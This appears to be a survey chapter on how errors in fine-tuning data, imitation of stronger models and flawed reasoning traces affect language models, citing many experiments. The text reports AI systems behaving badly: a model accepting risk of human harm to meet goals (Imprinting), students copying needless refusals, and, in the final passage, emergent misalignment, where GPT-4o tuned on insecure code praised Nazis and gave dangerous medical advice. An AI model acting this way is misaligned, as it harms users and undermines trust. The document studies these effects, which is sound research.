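| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
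| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Errors in the input made almost no difference. The training loss covers only the response, so the model isn't trained to reproduce a review's misspellings, and the review's label is still correct. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because a review with a tenth of its words misspelled is still readable, while a reversed label is completely wrong.

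The difference between the sentiment and translation results fits the frequency argument. A sentiment label can be reversed in only one way, and Qwen2 lost 37 points when 40% of the labels were reversed. The wrong translations were unrelated French sentences with little in common, and the two models that could translate lost about 2 points. The question-answering results fit less well, because Qwen2 lost 18 points even though the wrong answers were also varied.

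Llama-2's scores do not fall steadily as errors increase. On questions, it did far worse with 30% wrong answers than with 40%. When the researchers repeated the 40% sentiment run with three other random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapter, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Most other figures in the table come from single runs, so small differences between models mean little. Llama-2's learning rate, which was ten times that of the other two models, may also have contributed to its instability on questions.

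The GPT-2 sentiment figure comes from reversing the labels of examples that the researchers had selected for their influence on the model. When they reversed labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3% instead of 75.5%. If they selected the other models' examples in the same way, the table overstates the effect of accidental errors. All three models are also old, with the newest dating from 2024.

The researchers compared the internal activations of models trained on clean and corrupted data. The early layers stayed similar, and the differences grew in later layers, which carry more information about the answer. Attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, changed only slightly. Reversing 40% of the labels altered Qwen2's internal processing even on reviews where its prediction stayed the same. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure, its final layer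 scored 0.61 on those reviews and 0.26 on reviews where the prediction changed. Two clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89.

### Corrupted copies of instruction datasets

Sentiment labels are much simpler than the responses in a general instruction dataset. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) corrupted 25% to 100% of the responses in 11,265 examples from Alpaca and the human-written Dolly dataset. They trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they replaced each response they corrupted with one from a different example. In another, a Gemini model wrote responses that followed the requested format but contradicted the content.

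Average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero as the share of mismatched responses rose, and the models gave irrelevant answers almost all the time only when every training response was irrelevant. Many models picked up the contradictory pattern when only 25% of the examples contained it, a lower share than frequency matching predicts. Larger models learned it better. A likely reason is that "contradict the request" is a rule that applies to any prompt, and more capable models follow it better.

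Scaria and colleagues also trained models on responses with the letters in reverse order. When 25% of the training responses were reversed, nearly all outputs were reversed and accuracy was close to zero. A model that matched the training frequency would produce reversed text only about a quarter of the time, so this result needs independent confirmation. The evaluation also reversed each output before scoring its accuracy, so a correct answer in normal spelling would have counted as wrong.

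Das and colleagues used errors that look more like ordinary mistakes. They corrupted half of the responses in 10,000 examples each from Super-NaturalInstructions, Dolly and the cleaned Alpaca, then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the examples. A program changed "True" to "False" and replaced numbers with random ones, and GPT-4 rewrote longer responses to be incorrect.

The reported drop for Super-NaturalInstructions is hard to interpret. Even the model trained on the clean version scored only 0.081 out of 1 for word overlap with the reference answers. The corruption also mixed errors that agree with each other, such as reversed true-or-false answers at exactly the 50% limit, with random numbers, which rarely agree.

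### Scrambled instructions with correct answers

If wrong responses cause most of the harm, models should tolerate badly worded instructions as long as the responses are right. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* with 122,806 examples and larger models: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in up to 100% of the instructions and trained the models for one epoch.

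On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 75.8% before tuning, 78.1% after tuning on clean instructions and 78.6% when every instruction was damaged, so the damage did not reduce the benefit of tuning. The smaller Qwen model scored 74.3% in all three conditions, so its result provides little evidence about the effect of damaged instructions. In a separate test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did about as well when trained on instructions with their words in completely random order as when trained on the originals. Alajrami and colleagues left the input text that came with the instructions intact, and a model can often infer the task from that text and the correct response.

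On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.0%, 66.0%, 62.7%, 62.9% and 66.2% as the share of damaged instructions rose from zero to 100%. The gains are too irregular to establish that damaged instructions improve a model by discouraging it from relying on exact wording, as has been suggested.

Small changes in a model's scores after tuning can also come from how it is tested. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed only the required answer format, and an untuned model's accuracy moved by up to 70 points on one test. In another case, correcting the limit on response length turned an apparent gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into a large loss.

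### Which errors a model learns

There is little evidence on how wrong answers affect larger models. The 70- and 72-billion-parameter models above were trained only on correct answers. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did much worse than its untuned version after fine-tuning on data that was 10% incorrect, a larger drop than frequency matching predicts. None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026.

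Results from the smaller models support the more limited conclusion that these models tolerate errors in an instruction's wording, as well as scattered wrong answers if most answers to similar prompts are correct. They learn errors that follow a pattern, and increasing their size does not prevent this. A dataset's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because an error can be rare in the whole dataset and still affect almost every example of one kind.

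Alpaca contains both kinds of error. Its miscalculated averages are wrong in different ways and appear among many correct calculations, so they probably do little harm. Other prompts ask about articles or images that are missing. If the responses usually invent that material, they are more likely to teach the model to do the same.

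## What a model picks up from a stronger model's outputs

The responses in Alpaca came from an OpenAI model that was stronger than the open models people trained on them. Researchers call such responses imitation data, the model that writes them the teacher, and the model trained on them the student. A student can copy its teacher's errors just as it can copy a human writer's. Imitation data can harm the student even when every response is correct, because the teacher may state facts that the student never learned in pretraining.

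### Why imitation data became common

Imitation data is cheap and easy to collect. Anyone with access to ChatGPT could save its responses, and by 2023 users had posted large numbers of them on the web. Several open-source projects trained models on these responses and reported that they had almost matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Developers still train on the outputs of strong competing models, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025).

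Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the claims of near parity in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord. For a narrow dataset, they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia subjects.

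About 70 crowd workers compared the broad models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same trends. On the benchmarks MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval (a programming test), however, the broad models did no better than the untuned models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more imitation data did not help, but using a larger base model did.

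The scores on Natural Questions, in percent, also show the difference between broad and narrow imitation. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 narrow questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Some of this difference probably comes from format. The test accepts only answers that exactly match a reference, so a model trained to reply in paragraphs can lose points for a correct answer, while a model trained on replies of a few words gains them. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks. The 7-point fall is therefore weak evidence that the smaller LLaMA lost knowledge. The narrow dataset's gain also probably doesn't come mostly from new facts, since 6,000 examples can cover only a small part of what might be on the test. The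 dataset more likely taught the models to state, in the required form, facts they already had.

### Style without the facts

The broad models copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT response to the same prompt also used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 classified 57% of the untuned model's outputs as authoritative in tone, compared with 99% after training on only 20 million tokens.

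In one example from the study, the imitation model had to explain how actor-critic algorithms, a family of training methods, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. Its answer had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, much like ChatGPT's. But it stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard method has no critic. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

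The training loss helps explain why style transfers much faster than knowledge. Nearly every response in the dataset has the same tone and layout, so thousands of examples change the parameters in the same direction. A particular fact may appear only once, and learning it does little to help the model answer other questions. The pretraining data also contains plenty of lists and confident prose, so fine-tuning only has to make them more likely.

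### When imitation transfers skill

The study's title is too sweeping to describe later work. An early counterexample was Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained in 2023 on step-by-step explanations from OpenAI's models instead of short answers. Reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer, provided a stronger counterexample in 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the R1 model's reasoning ability transfers to smaller models. The DeepSeek team fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples selected from R1's outputs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, reports results for two models with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. The model fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the problems, while the one the team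 trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

The project made that comparison itself, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, and the reinforcement-learning result depends on how well the team tuned that run. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys other groups' efforts to get better results from reinforcement learning on small models. Distillation's lead over reinforcement learning may therefore be smaller than 25 points, but a score of 72.6% reflects far more than a change of style.

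The two results are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works on a narrow task and that the base model matters most, and DeepSeek used stronger base models and several times as many examples, with an emphasis on reasoning. The content of the examples also differs. A worked solution shows the steps, sometimes with mistakes, and a student model that can already do most of the individual steps can learn from it when to check a result or try another method. Those habits apply to other problems, whereas learning where one town is doesn't help a model locate another.

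Style and skill are also harder to separate than the 2023 study implies. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave every training response the same structure. A student model trained on these responses improved more than one trained on a stronger model's original reasoning.

### How a correct answer can teach guessing

Gudibande and colleagues warned that training on a better model's facts might teach a student model to guess. Consider the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the correct answer "Hubbard County". A student that has seen this fact in pretraining only needs to make the answer more probable. A student that has not seen it can lower its loss by memorizing the pair, or by learning to answer questions of this form with the name of a specific place. Learning to name a place affects its answers to every similar question, including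 those it cannot answer. Since this student's parameters don't support "Hubbard County" over any other county, the example encourages unsupported claims much as a false one would.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, put this into a formula. Let $D_{\text{unf}}$ be the training examples that ask about things unfamiliar to the pretrained model. If the model cannot connect each question to its answer, the best it can do is to find one distribution of answers for all of them:

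$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}} -\log P(y_i)$$

The solution is again frequency matching, applied to a whole class of questions instead of one. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to this distribution for any unfamiliar question.

A test of the prediction used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one set of multiple-choice training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. The trained model answered familiar test questions normally, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved toward an even split between B and C.

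In a second test, on trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" replies to randomly chosen examples, how often the model gave the reply no longer depended on familiarity. The effect therefore depended on which training questions received the reply.

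Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $5p-3$. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing had the higher expected reward whenever $p$ was above 0, and the trained models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, guessing was better only if $p$ was above 0.6, and the trained models abstained on unfamiliar questions.

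### Measuring the effect of unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is fine-tuned on facts it doesn't know. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected the most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. They classified a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, using the dataset's reference answers in all of them.

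The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. With further training, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs when half the examples were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were. The model trained only on unknown examples also dropped from 95.6% to 55.8% accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning.

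A linear equation described these runs well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. Learning the unknown half of a dataset lowers accuracy by about 4 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. The effect also spread to other kinds of question. For example, training on where places are could make the model less accurate about who founded a company, although the coefficients for such cases were less than half as large.

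Stopping early and removing the unknown examples each avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabeling the unknown half with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training no longer reduced that accuracy. But it answered only 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% without relabeling, so it also withheld some answers that it would have got right.

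A model trained on facts that PaLM 2-S sometimes answered correctly scored 43.6%, higher than the 40.5% scored by one trained on facts it always answered correctly. These figures come from one model and very short answers. Instruction tuning also often lasts only a few epochs, so the large drops in accuracy after 50 epochs probably overstate the harm in an ordinary run. Kang and colleagues' result is more worrying for imitation data, because a model can learn the usual form of an answer long before it memorizes individual facts.

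*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes later work on another way that models come to give false answers. After a model learned new facts, the names in the answers it had learned also became more probable in unrelated contexts.

### How much of the lost accuracy a prompt recovers

The model may still have facts that it no longer gives in its answers. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on either facts it already knew or facts it didn't, and stopped training at the best point. The model trained on known facts answered 40.3% of the test questions correctly, and the one trained on unknown facts answered 28.3%. Adding a few example questions with reasoned answers to the prompt raised these scores to 43.5% and 41.6%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to about 2.

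The reported result uses whichever of three sets of prompt examples worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, so the remaining gap probably looks a little too small. Even so, a prompt could not have restored so many answers if fine-tuning had erased them. Rewording the question without adding examples left a large gap, and most users do not put worked examples in their prompts.

The recovery did not extend to every task. On MMLU questions, examples in the prompt helped both models but widened the gap from 3 points to 13. In written biographies, where the gap started at about 3 points, the examples made almost no difference. Gong and colleagues warn that researchers who test training data only with prompts that contain examples may miss the harm it does under ordinary prompts.

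### How often students repeat a teacher's errors

A student trained on a teacher's outputs can make the teacher's errors at a similar rate. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, measured this with a planted error. The task was to score eight items and return the scores as a list. They trained teachers on data in which a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item, and the teachers then made this mistake in 19% to 22% of their outputs. Before fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, the students almost never made it. Afterwards, six students from four model families made it 19 to 23 percentage points more often. This increase is almost exactly what frequency matching predicts, and the larger students were no less likely to pick up the error.

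Some developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher grades every token. Whether errors transfer then depends on the loss. Let $p$ be the student's probability of making the error at the point where it can occur, $q$ the teacher's probability, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Two common losses, forward KL and reverse KL, change the student's log-odds of making the error, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, at these rates:

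$$\text{forward: } 2\eta\,(q-p) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The rate for reverse KL contains the factor $p$, so it is very small for an error that the student hardly ever makes. With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.0007$, the rate is about $0.4\eta$ for forward KL and $0.008\eta$ for reverse KL. After 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 points, and reverse KL raised them by less than 0.05 points.

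Reverse KL mostly delays the error. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired it. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs came to make it at least half as often as the teacher within the original 42 steps. The equations correctly predict which loss passes on the error quickly, but Li and colleagues found that they do not predict how quickly.

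A test that always takes the most probable token can miss an inherited error that the student makes only 20% of the time. Such tests missed errors in the Qwen3 students but revealed problems in Olmo 3 and Llama. Li and colleagues recommend also checking sampled outputs.

The planted errors each depended on a single token, which makes them easy to copy. When the teacher's error was a wrong ten-token ID, students trained with forward KL learned to deviate from the real IDs but did not reproduce the teacher's version. A false claim in natural text may be more like the wrong ID than like a single-token error.

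Counts of naturally occurring errors are harder to find for language models, but *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) provides one for small classifiers of particle-physics data. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student did when trained without a teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added, so students usually did better with an imperfect teacher than without one.

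### Copied names, refusals and dispositions

A statement that is true of a stronger model can become false when a student model repeats it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) records the response "I am ChatGPT" from a different model, Spark. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proposes using such contradictions to measure how much one model derives from another.

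A model can call itself by the name of a competitor's model even if its developer did not deliberately train it on that competitor's outputs. It can pick up the name from web pages that contain the other model's answers, or guess a famous name when it has little information about itself. Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

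Refusals transfer like other parts of a teacher's style. The more ChatGPT output Gudibande and colleagues trained their models on, the less toxic the models' text became, because the models learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT does. This saves developers from collecting safety examples, but a student could pick up needless refusals just as easily.

A student model can still pick up some of its teacher's behaviour after the refusals are removed and every answer is checked. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one more willing and one less willing to accept a risk of human harm to meet its goals in workplace scenarios. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers, none of which included a refusal.

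Students trained on these answers moved toward their own teacher's choices. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of scenarios after training on the cautious teacher's answers, and in 31.0% after training on the other teacher's. Much of this gap came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have continued differently, often with ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those tokens out of the loss reduced the gap from 28 to 20 percentage points for this student and from 23 to 10 for another.

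The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and one of its three students showed almost none. Neither family of teachers consistently changed how often students refused openly harmful requests. Tang and Yen deliberately trained the teachers to differ, so their figures do not measure the size of the effect for two ordinary teachers. Their results still show that checking answers for correctness can miss something a student will learn from them.

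## Training on worked solutions that contain mistakes

Developers who train a student model on a reasoning model's solutions often discard any solution whose final answer doesn't match a reference. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works out a problem, can run to thousands of tokens, and one mistake can make its final answer wrong. If a multiplication error spoils the last 200 tokens of a 4,000-token trace, the other 95% are still sound and can teach the student to check its work and backtrack.

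Traces with correct final answers also contain mistakes. A model may write that 17 × 6 is 112, compare this with 17 × 5 = 85, and correct it to 102. A student model given this trace is trained on a wrong statement, but also on how to find and correct it. Whether the final answer is correct is therefore only a rough guide to what the student learns from a trace.

### Wrong answers, altered digits and shuffled steps

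In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces with correct answers, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then trained the same model on an equal number of traces with wrong answers, and on damaged copies of the correct ones.

In some copies they replaced digits with random ones. In others they split each trace wherever QwQ checked its work or changed direction, then deleted the resulting steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. These structural changes left the final write-up of the solution intact. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over four mathematics tests, and separately for the hardest, AIME 2024.

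| Training data | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 26.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5 | 10.0 |

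Training only on wrong answers gave about two-thirds of the improvement that correct traces gave. Most of the remaining 3.2-point gap comes from a difference of three problems on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Other results in the study vary by as much for no clear reason. For example, deleting 20% of the sentences with words like "wait" gave an average of 62.3%, while deleting 50% gave 65.9%. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss from wrong answers, but its results vary too much to measure a small one.

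Frequency matching helps explain the results for altered digits. When 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time, because some random digits are correct by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. When all the digits are random, the correct one is no more common than the others.

Training on shuffled steps taught the model to imitate the wording of reasoning. Over 92% of its responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, the model sometimes wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than its content, which has little effect. But shuffling also introduces errors into every example, because most steps no longer follow from the text before them. A trace with a wrong answer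 may contain only one bad step, so some of the difference between the two results may come from the number of errors.

More backtracking is not always better. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that removing traces that often branched into new approaches raised accuracy by an average of 3.6% on five reasoning benchmarks. The filter was based on the traces' reasoning patterns, not their answers.

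### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

Wrong traces tend to come from harder problems, because teacher models fail on those more often. A student model may also learn more from hard problems, which could hide the harm from wrong steps. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and wrong traces, but they do not describe matching them by problem.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, came closer to a matched comparison. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and, where possible, kept one correct and one wrong solution. They then trained smaller models separately on the correct solutions, the wrong solutions and, where these existed, human-written solutions. The tasks were MATH, GSM8K, the programming test MBPP and Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. The table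 shows the best accuracy during training, in percent.

| Task | Student | Human-written | Generated, correct | Generated, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MATH | Gemma 9B | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MBPP | Gemma 2B | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP | Llama 8B | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 47 | 45 |
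| Countdown | Gemma 2B | – | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | – | 38 | 21 |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | – | 34 | 18 |

Training on a model's wrong solutions worked better than training on correct human ones in every row that has both. But the two kinds of solution differ in style as well as correctness. When the researchers had the larger Gemma model reword the human solutions for MATH without changing their content, the 9-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 30% to 37%, the highest of any training set. This suggests that a student learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

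The comparison between correct and wrong generated solutions is more informative. Training on correct solutions gave better results on every task except GSM8K, where the two sets of problems were also matched least well. The larger Gemma model made few mistakes on GSM8K, so the wrong solutions covered only 594 problems, while the correct ones were a random sample from a much larger set. The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may explain why training on them gave scores one or two points higher.

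### When the model does not already have the skill

On Countdown, training on correct solutions gave about twice the accuracy of training on wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, none of the student models solved any of the puzzles without examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues' model, by contrast, already solved 84.8% of their MATH test problems before fine-tuning. A model that can already multiply can ignore many of the multiplication errors in a trace.

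Li and colleagues found other evidence that the student model's existing skill matters. Their fine-tuned models scored about as well in one attempt as the untuned versions did when counting only the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, improved only slightly after training on correct traces. Fine-tuning on these traces seems largely to make a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve.

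Even on familiar tasks, too much bad reasoning in the training data harms a student model. Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma model write solutions to MATH problems that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on a mix of these and correct solutions. Its accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when all were. The untuned model scored 12%, so training only on flawed solutions left the model less accurate than it was before training.

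Training on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, about the same as training on the mixture in which a quarter of the solutions were flawed. The ordinary wrong solutions did less harm than the invented ones because much of their reasoning was sound. The researchers read ten wrong solutions from the larger Gemma model and found only minor problems in six of them.

### Filtering traces by their answers

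Most developers have a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, and must decide whether to pay for checking them. While building an open dataset for reasoning models, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested whether filtering answers helps. DeepSeek-R1 generated 63,200 answers for each experiment, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 that passed a filter. On the mathematics data, the trained model averaged 61.4% on mathematics tests when a GPT model had checked the answers, 64.8% when the researchers chose 31,600 answers at random, and 65.6% when they used all 63,200. No filter clearly beat using everything for mathematics, code or science, so the project stopped filtering answers.

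With an earlier version of the dataset, verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1% to 64.5%. This is evidence against the idea that only weaker models need correct traces, although two pairs of runs are too few to establish a trend.

A filter can fail to help because the checker makes mistakes: a wrong test can reject a correct program or accept a broken one. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a test for each Python program and kept only the programs that passed. A model trained on the filtered programs scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 38.5% for one trained on an unfiltered sample of the same size.

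Filtering also removes more of the hard problems, because the teacher fails on them more often. Guha and colleagues found that selecting difficult questions, or those that drew long responses, improved results by 4 to 6 points over random selection. Some useful problems also have no answer that a program can check. When the researchers removed proof questions, the average score fell from 41.9% to 39.4%.

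A correct final answer also does not guarantee sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues judged four of ten Gemma solutions with correct answers to be fundamentally flawed. One of these was meant to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counted some choices more than once and missed others, but reached the correct total of 9. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this solution and discard one that used the right method but made an error in the last addition. The sample is far too small to estimate how often such a filter would make either mistake.

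### Beyond mathematics

Evidence from other subjects is thinner and less consistent. The MBPP results above show a small advantage of 2 to 6 points for correct programs. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports the opposite for transfer from mathematics to other reasoning tasks. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on traces with wrong answers improved it more broadly than training it only on correct ones, which mostly helped with mathematics. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the wrong traces. If so, a more varied set of correct traces might help just as much.

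Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, where they found that low-quality solutions broadly hurt performance in other subjects, while long traces with verified answers consistently improved it. Low quality covers more than wrong final answers, so both findings could be true.

Training length could also explain some of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues found that performance outside the training subject first fell and then recovered as training continued, and *Learning from Mistakes* reports that models learned more slowly from wrong traces. Two datasets could therefore rank differently depending on when training stops.

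All of these tests use problems that a model can solve by reasoning, so they don't show that a student model can safely learn from a trace that gets a date or a drug dose wrong. A student model that hasn't learned the correct fact would not find such an error by checking and backtracking.

### Wrong reference answers in reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, the student model learns to copy the worked solutions it is given. Many reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem and a program rewards those that match a reference answer. A wrong reference answer changes which of these attempts are rewarded but doesn't give the model any text to copy.

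Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, studied this with a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt $k$ has reward $r_k$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, training raises or lowers the attempt's probability in proportion to its advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

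Suppose the correct answer is 9 but the reference answer is 12. If five of eight attempts give 9, two give 12 and one gives 10, the two that match the reference have an advantage of 1.73, and the other six, including all the correct ones, have −0.58. If the reference answer is 500 and no attempt gives it, every reward is zero. Every advantage is then also zero, because a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it, like 12, and inactive if it never does, like 500.

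Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels, which were either active or inactive. They created the active labels from wrong answers the model had just given. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 24.8% before training. With 10% wrong labels, it reached 44.5% if they were inactive and 38.2% if they were active. With 90% wrong labels, the scores were 36.2% and 21.7%, so only active errors left the model worse than before training. These active labels are more harmful than most accidental errors would be, because an accidental error, such as a misprinted reference answer, will often be an answer the model never produces.

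Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate even on problems with wrong labels, because the model was learning from the correctly labeled ones. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced a label with the model's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had also been the most common in earlier epochs. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive errors and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. With 90% active errors, the average reached only 25.1%. The method relies on the correct answer becoming the most common one, so it could reinforce a mistake that the model makes consistently.

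## When wrong advice changes behaviour outside its subject

Wrong answers in training data usually make a model less accurate on similar questions. In some experiments, models fine-tuned on bad answers about one subject also gave harmful answers about unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

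The size of the effect depends on the test questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but only 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

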